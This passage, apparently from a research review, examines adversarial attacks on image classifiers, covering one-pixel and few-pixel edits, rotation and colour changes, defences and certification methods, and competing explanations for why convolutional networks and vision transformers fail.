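| Original, any wrong label | 22.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 |
| Original, one chosen wrong label | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The Kaggle set has 300,000 pictures, and Su and colleagues noticed by eye that some were rotated, clipped or blurred, or had bad pixels. They also attacked pictures that the networks had misclassified, apparently treating the network's own answer as correct, so a change from a wrong label to the right one could count as a success. On the original test set they attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the networks were more confident about these.

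The two experiments also counted successes differently. For the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one per wrong class, and counted the picture as fooled if any worked. Counting this way on the original pictures gave 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%, close to the rates from the direct search, so the counting method explains little of the gap. The targeted rates are less comparable, because the targeted search on the original pictures had only 300 candidates and 50 rounds.

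The paper's abstract leads with 68.36%, the average of the three Kaggle rates, but the lower figures better measure how often changing one pixel spoils a correct classification. Even these are high for a change to 0.1% of the picture, and they are hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up.

Some classes were much easier to confuse than others. The attack often got cats labelled as dogs but rarely as cars, and it got ships labelled as airplanes far more often than the reverse. Different one-pixel edits to one picture of a dog made AllConv give it each of the nine wrong labels.

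For ImageNet, Su and colleagues tested only AlexNet, which classified 57.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. They reported success on 16.04% of 150 pictures, or about 24. The sample is so small that the rate for all of ImageNet could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%. AlexNet's average confidence in its new answer was only 22.9%, partly because the search tried to lower the probability of the correct class, not raise that of any particular wrong one.

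### How well random dots do

A much simpler search changes one random pixel to a random colour and, if that fails, tries again. It fooled AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle pictures, Network in Network on 41.7% and VGG16 on 15.6%. Differential evolution raised the success rate by 19 percentage points for AllConv and 48 for VGG16, so the edits that fool VGG16 must be rarer or harder to find.

The paper gives two different budgets for this comparison, describing the random search as 100 tries per picture but also putting both searches at 80,000 network runs. The estimated share of harmful edits depends on which figure is used. If 100 tries give an even chance of success, about one edit in 145 is harmful, or more than 100 million of the 17 billion. If an even chance takes 80,000 tries, only about one edit in 115,000 is harmful.

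*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) gives a better idea of accidental damage. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and fooled a ResNet on 33% of them and LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on 59%. For each picture on which the attack worked, they then made the same colour change at a random pixel instead. This fooled the ResNet on 3.1% of those pictures and LeNet on 4.9%.

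That is about 1% of all 5,000 pictures for the ResNet and 3% for LeNet, assuming a random dot would also fail on the pictures where the search failed. Accuracy would then be roughly 99% and 97% with a random change, compared with 67% and 41% in the worst case. One faulty camera pixel in a random place would therefore rarely mislead these networks, whereas a random rotation and shift lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network tested by Engstrom and colleagues by about 32 percentage points.

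### From one pixel to a hundred

Attackers succeed much more often when they can change a few more pixels. Changing three pixels instead of one raised Su and colleagues' success rate against AllConv on the Kaggle pictures from 68.7% to 86.5%. They report 86.3% for five pixels, but attribute that figure to AllConv in one place and to Network in Network in another, so we can't tell from it whether the two extra pixels helped.

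Newer searches are stronger. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced a black-box method that alters a fixed number of pixels, randomly swaps some of them for others, and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) adds gradients to this kind of search, so the attacker must know the network's weights. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly after each attack of up to 10,000 steps per picture.

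| Network and pictures | Pixels changed | Share of picture | Random search | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 0.1% | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 0.2% | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Changing ten pixels was enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network on almost every picture. Changing fifty pixels in an ImageNet picture, about the same share as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 3–5%. Larger pictures therefore give little protection when the number of altered pixels grows in proportion, although fifty pixels give an attacker far more choices than one.

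The gradient helps less here than it does with faint noise, because it describes the effect of very small changes and an altered pixel can go all the way from black to white. Let m be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If g is the gradient of m for one pixel and v is the change to that pixel, the gradient predicts that m will change by g · v. The true change can differ from this by up to

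λC/2

where C is the number of colour values per pixel, usually 3, and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient itself can change. In measurements on the ordinary ResNet-18, the correlation between predicted and true effects was −0.09, so the predicted sizes were useless.

The new search therefore uses the gradient only to suggest pixels and colours, and keeps a change only if it moves the network's actual output closer to an error. When the search kept every suggestion instead, the CIFAR-10 networks it attacked were 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more accurate under attack. Gradients are also a poor guide for rotation attacks.

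Adversarial training against noise spread over the whole picture gave little protection against changes to a few pixels. With 20 pixels changed, nine CIFAR-10 networks trained this way kept between 3.1% and 11.8% accuracy. Two networks trained on few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%. As with rotation and colour, training helped mainly against the kind of change it included.

### How one pixel reaches the last layer

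When one pixel changes, a 3 by 3 filter gives different results at the nine positions where it covers that pixel. The next layer's filters cover those nine positions, so the change can spread to 5 by 5 positions, then 7 by 7, and after n layers (2n + 1) by (2n + 1). After sixteen such layers, a pixel in the middle of a CIFAR-10 picture can affect every position in the feature maps, and with subsampling fewer layers are needed. The strength of the effect depends on the weights.

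Vargas and Su made this visible with propagation maps. They ran a ResNet on the original picture and on the altered one, and at each position of layer i took the largest difference over all its filters k:

PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv)

FMᵢ,ₖ is the feature map for the original picture, and the version marked "adv" is for the altered picture. In a typical successful attack, the difference between the two maps began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and its values were close to the largest in the original.

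But a strong effect in the last layer did not always change the label. In one failed attack, on a picture of a horse, the difference was at least as strong as in the successful example, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% without changing the answer. In another, on an airplane, the difference was also strong, but confidence fell by only one percentage point. In a third, the difference faded almost to nothing. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks looked much alike, except that the successful ones tended to be nearer the centre of the picture. The maps therefore can't be used to predict which edits will work, though they do show how the influence travels through the network.

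Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters by making each successful colour change at one of the eight neighbouring pixels instead. This still fooled the ResNet 31.3% of the time, about ten times as often as the same change at a random pixel, and LeNet 33.1% of the time, about seven times as often. They concluded that the weakness lies in a receptive field, the patch of the picture that a unit in the network depends on, more than in individual pixels.

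Overlapping receptive fields would explain why neighbouring pixels share a weakness. But neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours and belong to the same part of the object, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Vargas and Su call the neighbours "equally vulnerable", which overstates the result, because moving the edit by one pixel made it fail about two times in three.

### Why the size of the picture matters

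One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but 0.002% of the 227 by 227 pixel pictures that Su and colleagues gave AlexNet. Networks for larger pictures also usually subsample more. After two halvings of the resolution, each remaining position corresponds to a block of about 4 by 4 original pixels, or 16 in all, and after five halvings it corresponds to about 32 by 32, or 1,024. A single pixel usually has much less influence on any one value after more halvings, although receptive fields overlap and extend beyond these blocks.

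The drop in success rate from 23–35% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet is only weak evidence for this explanation, since the two tests differed in other ways. Su and colleagues kept the same number of tries for ImageNet although its images had 50 times as many pixels to choose from, which probably lowered the success rate. AlexNet's poor accuracy and the 1,000 possible labels probably raised it.

They also altered the pictures after resizing them, whereas an attacker might only be able to alter the original file. If a program shrinks a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 227 by 227 by averaging, each new pixel blends about 19 old ones, so a change of 158 steps in one old pixel becomes a change of about 8. If the program instead keeps the nearest old pixel and ignores the rest, about 18 in 19 single-pixel edits are lost, but the others keep their full size. An attacker who knows the resizing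 method could edit only the pixels that the program keeps.

### Is the dot visible?

Su and colleagues changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps on CIFAR-10 and 158 on ImageNet, out of a possible 255. On a smooth background, such as sky or a plain wall, a change that large makes an obvious dot. People could easily miss it among the leaves of a tree or in a large photograph seen at normal size, which fits the paper's suggestion that changing so few pixels may keep an attack hidden. The paper circles the altered pixels in its ImageNet examples in red.

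The evidence on whether people notice one-pixel changes is unclear. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies, cites an 81% human detection rate for one version of the attack, yet describes the same method as making the change harder to notice.

An image with a visible dot can still count as an adversarial example under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition. A picture of a dog with one yellow pixel on its back still clearly shows a dog, whereas a large hue shift can make the right label uncertain. Visibility matters mainly when a person checks the pictures and could remove suspicious ones.

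Cameras are a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Morshed and colleagues point out that lens blur, sensor noise, compression and changes in lighting can disrupt an exact one-pixel change. They consider the attack more useful for probing networks than for harming real systems. They cite one physical attack on traffic-sign recognition that worked 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. An attacker who can write directly to the network's input, such as an uploaded medical image or a game screen, avoids these obstacles. In tests also cited in the review, one-pixel edits to pathology images of 64 by 64 pixels hid signs of dividing cells 91% of the time.

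### Removing the dot

A median filter sorts the nine values in the 3 by 3 block around each colour value and replaces that value with the middle one. If the red values in a block run from 90 to 98 in steps of one, with 94 in the centre, the median is 94. If an attacker changes the central value to 255, the median rises only to 95, so the filter removes the bright dot.

Changing one of the nine values moves the median by at most one place in the sorted order. An attacker needs to control five of the nine to set the median freely, so the filter is less secure against clusters of altered pixels. It also erases real details such as lines one pixel wide, because they fill only three of the nine places in a block. In a CIFAR-10 picture, such a line could be the mast of a ship.

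A program can also detect an attack by running the network on both the original picture and a smoothed copy, and raising an alarm if the answers differ too much. Su and colleagues didn't expect their attack to evade such checks any better than other few-pixel attacks. They objected that processing every picture twice slows down systems that must react in real time, such as security cameras and self-driving cars.

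Other defences try to restore only the damaged pixels. Morshed and colleagues give these figures for them:

- A network trained to remove noise, applied only to selected patches, stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, though it can also alter undamaged parts of a picture.
- A method that recovers the picture by solving an optimisation problem restored accuracy to 98.7% in tests with LeNet. It has a setting that someone must tune by hand.
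- A three-stage reconstruction, which locates damage by comparing pictures, kept accuracy at 92%.
- An anomaly detector for pathology pictures caught every attack but also raised false alarms over harmless flaws in the pictures.

These rates come from different networks and pictures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The false alarms are a serious problem. If one picture in 10,000 contains an attack and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false. Morshed and colleagues also cite a finding that JPEG compression cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method to 12.5%, but that attack changes every pixel slightly, not just one.

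A defence's high success rate also means little if the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know can include the repair step in the search and keep only edits that still fool the network after the repair. Su and colleagues note that small modifications to existing attacks had already defeated many earlier defences and detectors.

### Proving that no pixel will do

Some defences come with a proof that a given picture keeps its label whatever an attacker does to a few pixels. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) describes one that makes many copies of the picture, keeps a small random selection of pixels in each, erases the rest and uses the label the network gives to the most copies.

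Suppose the defence keeps 45 of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture. Any single pixel then appears in 4.4% of all possible copies. If the winning class has 90% of the votes, an attacker who alters one pixel cannot push its share below 85.6%, so the label stays the same. In the paper's test with this setting, the guarantee for the median picture covered any change to up to 8 pixels. The drawback is that the network must recognise objects from just 45 scattered pixels.

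Verification programs check an existing network without adding random votes. To verify that changing any one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture leaves the label the same, a program needs 1,024 checks, one for each pixel, and each check must cover every colour that pixel could take. For five pixels there are about 9 trillion combinations to check. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes a way to need fewer checks by using larger sets of pixels, each of which contains many of the smaller sets. If the label holds however pixels 1, 2 and 3 change, it also holds for changes to any two of them.

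*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) made the leading verifier about three times as fast on its hardest benchmarks by calculating tighter limits on how much changing a few pixels can alter the network's output. But each proof covers only one picture, so a network proven robust on many test pictures can still fail on the next camera frame.

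### Narrow evidence and the question of transformers

Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026, most of which rely on small pictures such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only four used highly varied data. Morshed and colleagues rate 28 of the studies as reproducible, but only two came with complete code. Most studies report how often the attack succeeded, but few report how many times the attacker had to run the network, which would determine how much effort a real attack would take.

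The studies also attack different networks with different settings, so their success rates can't show which search method is best. Differential evolution is the most common, but not necessarily the strongest. One newer method in the review, RISOPA, was 57 times as fast with a similar success rate, though it needs partial access to the network.

None of the 32 studies measured whether a vision transformer's patches protect it from one-pixel edits. A typical patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so an altered pixel is only one of 256, which Morshed and colleagues suggest might dilute the effect. But every patch can influence every other one from the first layer on, so a strong effect would not need many layers to spread.

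Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, found that transformers are more sensitive to changes at the centre of a patch than at its edges. They also poisoned a transformer's training data so that it learned to treat an odd pixel as a signal for the label they wanted. They could then control its answer on every test picture by changing a single pixel. This result is weak evidence of how a transformer trained on clean data would behave.

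Tests that alter more pixels give mixed results. *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports that transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack concentrated on a single patch, but that the ranking seemed to depend on how many pixels in the patch changed and how strongly. A one-pixel edit changes the fewest pixels possible, but often by a large amount, so we can't tell from these results which kind of network would resist it better.

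In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, XCiT transformers did better than convolutional networks. With 20 pixels changed in each picture, one XCiT kept 44.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 10.5% to 20.3% for three convolutional networks, and another kept 8.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for four. All of these networks had undergone adversarial training against faint noise, and XCiT contains convolutional layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the patches.

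## Competing explanations of the failures

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples but have not agreed on one. Experiments can test each explanation, for example by checking which changes are harmless or which kind of training helps. Aliasing from subsampling explains much of the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts but not the other failures.

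### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the failures on linearity, because thousands of tiny input changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* gives a worked example in which raising or lowering every input by 0.5 increases the weighted sum from about −2 to 1.5, and so the probability of class "A" from 12% to 82%.

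Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks aren't linear overall. If linearity causes the failures, a purely linear classifier should fail too. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, a linear classifier without hidden layers misread 99.9% of handwritten digits. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned centre, misread 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its wrong answers. When the linear classifier and a deep network both misread a digit altered to fool the deep network, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

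Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the output is an exact linear function within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region on the straight line from a picture to a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method. The line crossed many regions, whereas the strict linear explanation predicts that both pictures lie in the same one. In one set of tests, it typically crossed 36% more regions than an equally long line in a random direction. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist faint noise were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions over the same distance.

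These results rule out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version remains possible. The fast gradient sign method uses only the direction in which to move each value, so it can work even when the gradient gives a very poor estimate of the size of the effect. A linear function with small weights also changes little when its input changes slightly, so a network can become more linear and more resistant at the same time. But linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites Tanay and Griffin, who found classes for which linear classifiers have none.

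One-pixel edits are harder for this explanation to account for. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, and its score for a picture is 0.9 above the point where the label changes. Moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.96, enough to change the label. Changing one pixel shifts it by at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, a thirtieth of what is needed. A one-pixel edit can succeed only if the network is far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, or if its response to a large change is far from linear. Su and colleagues concluded from the success of such edits that an accumulation of small changes might not be necessary to explain the sensitivity of natural images.

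The argument doesn't cover hue shifts or rotations either, because these change many pixels by large amounts. Goodfellow and colleagues do mention fooling networks by "rotating" an input through a small angle, but they mean turning the vector of pixel values towards the gradient, not tilting the picture.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A network's decision boundary is the set of images for which its two highest class scores are equal. Drawing on earlier work, Su and colleagues suggest that many natural images lie close to such a boundary. By itself, this only restates the problem, because a small change can alter the label only if a boundary is nearby.

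The idea becomes more useful when it specifies a direction and a way of measuring distance. If a linear classifier's score for a picture is s above the boundary and its weights are wᵢ, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is:

- s / Σ|wᵢ| for every value, if all of them may change
- s / √(Σwᵢ²) in Euclidean length
- s / max|wᵢ| if only one value may change

In the example above, these come to 0.03, 1.6 and 90. The last is impossible because values run only from 0 to 1. So the same picture can be very close to the boundary by one measure and unable to reach it by another. Training that moves the boundary away in the directions of faint noise may leave it close in the direction of a hue shift.

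Boundaries also help explain which labels get confused. Su and colleagues could often push one picture into several wrong classes, which suggests it lay near several boundaries. They also found classes whose pictures were easy to push into other classes, although few pictures from other classes could be pushed into them. They suggest that such a class may occupy a long, thin region, so its pictures lie near the edge. On the Kaggle pictures, different networks had this imbalance in different classes, so it probably came from each network's training or design rather than from the objects.

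*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) used controlled experiments to compare possible causes of the errors networks make when inputs are changed almost imperceptibly. Geometric factors, such as the geometry of the categories, tended to be more direct causes, while statistical factors magnified the effect, especially the networks' high confidence in wrong answers.

The shape of the boundary seems to depend on the kind of change. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily further in the harmful direction, the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide, unbroken range. When Engstrom and colleagues rotated images, they found harmful angles scattered among harmless ones. The images are close to the boundary in both cases, but that doesn't explain either pattern.

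### Upright, centred and normally coloured photographs

Another explanation is that networks learn to ignore only the kinds of variation that their training pictures contain. Azulay and Weiss measured this variation in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier class by marking the dogs' eyes by hand, and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn to label these correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner. Similarly, it can learn to label upright buildings and yellow lemons without learning to recognise rotated buildings or lemons of another hue.

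If this explanation is right, networks should make more errors on unusual pictures, and data augmentation should help with the changes it covers. As predicted, one-pixel shifts changed answers mainly for unusual photographs, and training on recoloured copies prevented most of the colour failures that Hosseini and Poovendran found.

Augmentation leaves worst-case failures because it lowers the average loss over random changes. Suppose a network misreads a picture at 1% of all combinations of angle and shift. The failure appears in about one in a hundred random copies, so fixing it barely lowers the average loss, but an opponent who tries every combination will always find it. If each training step instead draws ten copies and uses the one with the highest loss, the chance of drawing a harmful combination rises to almost 10%. This fits the results of Engstrom and colleagues on ImageNet, where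 training on the worst of ten copies worked much better than ordinary augmentation. Even a network that handles every angle of its training pictures must generalise to new pictures.

Random augmentation works much better when the attack space has few dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack. The networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random augmentation helped far more against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. These attacks have only three dimensions, so random draws soon come close to every combination. A digit has 784 pixel values, so random noise almost never lines up with the most harmful direction.

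However, unfamiliar changes don't always fool a network. Few training photographs contain a stray bright dot, yet a dot of random colour in a random place rarely changes a network's answer. Gaps in the training data explain why training didn't correct a network's dependence on colour or angle, but they don't predict which unfamiliar pictures will fool it.

### Texture, colour and shape

People recognise objects mainly by shape, and a network that relied on surface texture instead might fail when the texture changed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether networks rely on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four convolutional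 networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture category, people chose shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Answers that matched neither category were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion they tried, though not under blur. A network can classify many ordinary ImageNet pictures without learning whole shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by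 9 pixels, without learning how they fitted together, still had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure was 10.0%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what this experiment measured. The texture images also carried colour and local shape, such as parts of outlines. Texture filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal. People answered by clicking icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. More generally, a network may prefer texture when two cues conflict without depending on it in normal pictures.

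Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each classifier's accuracy on the original pictures. The last four networks are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional.

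| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
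| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture and 72% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence.

The two losses aren't fully comparable, because the filter was gentler than the shuffling. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where tiles meet, and some modern training methods use augmentation that resembles it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary networks need more than texture, but it doesn't show that they need shape more than texture.

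Both studies suggest that ordinary ImageNet networks use local detail more than people do, and that training strongly affects how much they do so. Subject matter also affects which features a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it depended more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture.

A preference for texture explains little about hue shifts. In the experiments by Kihara and colleagues, training on a mixture of ordinary and repainted pictures raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on sketches by 7.1 points but barely helped it with hue shifts. The network trained on edge drawings and the one trained on event-camera recordings both did better under hue shifts, by similar amounts, but the event-camera network chose shape more often (37.5% of the time, compared with 27.0%). Tolerance of hue shifts and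 preference for shape are therefore at least partly separate.

### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns in adversarial noise are real clues to an object's class that people can't see or don't use. They define a feature g as a function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

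y · g(x)

is above zero, because it then tends to point to the correct class. It is robustly useful if the average of

the minimum over δ of y · g(x + δ)

is also above zero, where δ is any change the attacker may make. A feature that passes the first test but fails the second improves ordinary accuracy and gives an attacker something to exploit.

To test the idea, they added faint noise to training pictures so that an ordinary network gave each one a chosen wrong label, and then relabelled the picture to match. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was relabelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 pictures with the correct labels. It labelled about 63% correctly when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, and about 44% when each class always received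 the label of the next class in the list, compared with 10% for guessing.

The 44% result is more striking because the visible content of every training picture was paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible features would have mislabelled every dog in the test, so the noise must have carried information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs. This explains why an altered picture often fools several networks, since they can all learn the same hidden clues. It also explains why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, since it discourages networks from using clues that work.

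The experiment concerns faint noise, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the other changes. Colour, for example, is a predictive feature that people readily understand, because they know that most lemons are yellow. Hue shifts and faint noise may both fool networks because ordinary training rewards any clue that predicts the label, whether or not people would consider it relevant.

The idea also fits Kihara and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training makes a network rely more on colour, since the network stops using clues that noise can alter. But the effect is modest. Averaged over all ten hue angles, their adversarially trained network was about 15 points less accurate than on unaltered pictures, compared with a drop of 12 for the ordinary network.

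### Is convolution to blame?

If convolution caused these failures, vision transformers should largely avoid them. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, DeiT, Swin and CLIP withstood disruption of local shape better than any convolutional network, but ViT did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training. The convolutional networks differed far more among themselves: MobileNetV3 kept 22% of its original accuracy and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. The transformers were also about three times as large as the ResNets and ConvNeXts, so their advantage may not come from the lack of convolution.

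The tests in earlier sections have similar problems:

- **Hue and other colour changes.** Natural Color Fool caused fewer errors in transformers than in ResNet-50, but Yuan and colleagues had designed the pictures to fool a convolutional network, ResNet-18. An attack aimed at each transformer directly might have done more damage.
- **Rotation.** A vision transformer lost slightly less accuracy than ResNet-50 under random turns, but it also started with higher accuracy, and nobody searched for its worst angle.
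- **One-pixel shifts.** OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than ResNet-50's, but the two had learned from very different collections of pictures.
- **One-pixel edits.** Morshed and colleagues' review includes no test of whether a transformer's patches protect it.

A fair comparison would train both kinds of network, at about the same size, on the same pictures with the same augmentation, then search separately for the change that most harms each one. None of these studies does all of this, so although they show that removing convolution doesn't solve the problem, they can't show how much convolution contributes to it.

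Faint noise also grows as it passes through a transformer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared how a 12-layer vision transformer processed 500 pictures and altered copies of them. The internal features of each pair stayed very similar in the first three layers, grew less similar in the middle ones and differed sharply in the last three. Vargas and Su saw a one-pixel change spread similarly through a convolutional ResNet.

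The way a transformer represents position affects how well it copes with rotation. A transformer relates the patches of a picture without regard to their order, so it needs a positional encoding, which is extra information about where each patch belongs. The usual learned encoding is a list of numbers for each position, found during training. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared this with an encoding computed from how similar the patches are to one another. They trained the same small transformer with each encoding, using only upright pictures, and tested it on rotated ones. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

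| Pictures | Angle | Similarity-based encoding | Learned encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows, 4 directions | 5° | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Arrows, 4 directions | 25° | 82.5 | 33.5 |
| Digits, 10 classes | 15° | 86.2 | 66.3 |
| Digits, 10 classes | 45° | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 5° | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 30° | 23.8 | 32.8 |
| Shapes, 4 classes | 15° | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| Shapes, 4 classes | 45° | 63.5 | 69.8 |

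The similarity-based encoding was more accurate at small angles, but the learned one overtook it at 30 degrees for clothing and at 45 degrees for shapes. Both networks lost much of their accuracy as the angle grew, although neither was a standard convolutional network. The results don't include accuracy on upright pictures, so the similarity-based encoding may have had part of its advantage before any rotation.

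Santomauro and colleagues also prove that the similarity-based encoding changes only gradually:

‖E(RX) − E(X)‖ ≤ C · ‖RX − X‖

Here X is the set of patch features, R is a rotation, E is the encoding and C is a constant that depends on the network. R rotates the list of numbers that describes each patch. Tilting a picture is different because it also moves parts of the object from one patch to another. The theorem also can't explain the advantage over the learned encoding, which doesn't change because it assigns the same numbers to each position whatever the picture shows. The measured differences are better evidence than the proof, but they don't show whether convolution makes rotation harder, because the test didn't include a convolutional network.

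### One weakness or several

Remedies for one kind of change mostly don't help with the others, which suggests that the failures don't all come from a single weakness. Adversarial training against faint noise gave CIFAR-10 networks almost no protection against large hue shifts or against rotations and translations, and on MNIST it made rotations and translations far more damaging. Networks built to tolerate translations were no more robust to rotation, and training on repainted pictures barely improved robustness to hue shifts.

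Adversarial training against faint noise also helped against ReColorAdv's slight recolourings. The protection seems to extend to other changes that are small in pixel distance, even if people would describe them differently from noise.

This is good evidence for several weaknesses, but they may share a cause. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for depending on colour, angle or faint patterns if these help label the training pictures. Each dependence then needs its own correction, which would explain why the remedies are so specific. Aliasing instead comes from the network's structure, although training can make it better or worse.

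A more direct test would check whether the same pictures fail under each kind of change. If pictures fail mainly because they are generally close to the decision boundary, those vulnerable to one-pixel edits should also be unusually vulnerable to hue shifts and rotations. If the weaknesses are separate, the failures should overlap much less among pictures that the network classifies with equal confidence. None of the studies above measured this overlap across all three changes.

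## Networks built or certified to withstand rotation and colour change

With data augmentation, a network learns tolerance from examples, but no training set includes every angle and colour. Researchers have also built tolerance into the network's structure, penalised inconsistent answers during training, and proved that no change within a stated range alters the label the network gives. All these methods depend on the right answer staying the same when a picture is rotated or its colours change, which isn't always the case.

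### Filters in four orientations

Standard convolution slides a filter across the picture without rotating it, so a network has to learn separate filters for vertical and horizontal edges. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) also rotated each filter by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and applied all four versions, which share one set of weights.

For example, a two-by-two-pixel filter might have weights of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. On a patch that is white (1) on the left and black (0) on the right, the filter's four rotated versions give 2, 0, −2 and 0. After the patch is turned a quarter turn clockwise, the white half is on top and they give 0, 2, 0 and −2. These are the same four numbers moved one place along, so the largest is still 2.

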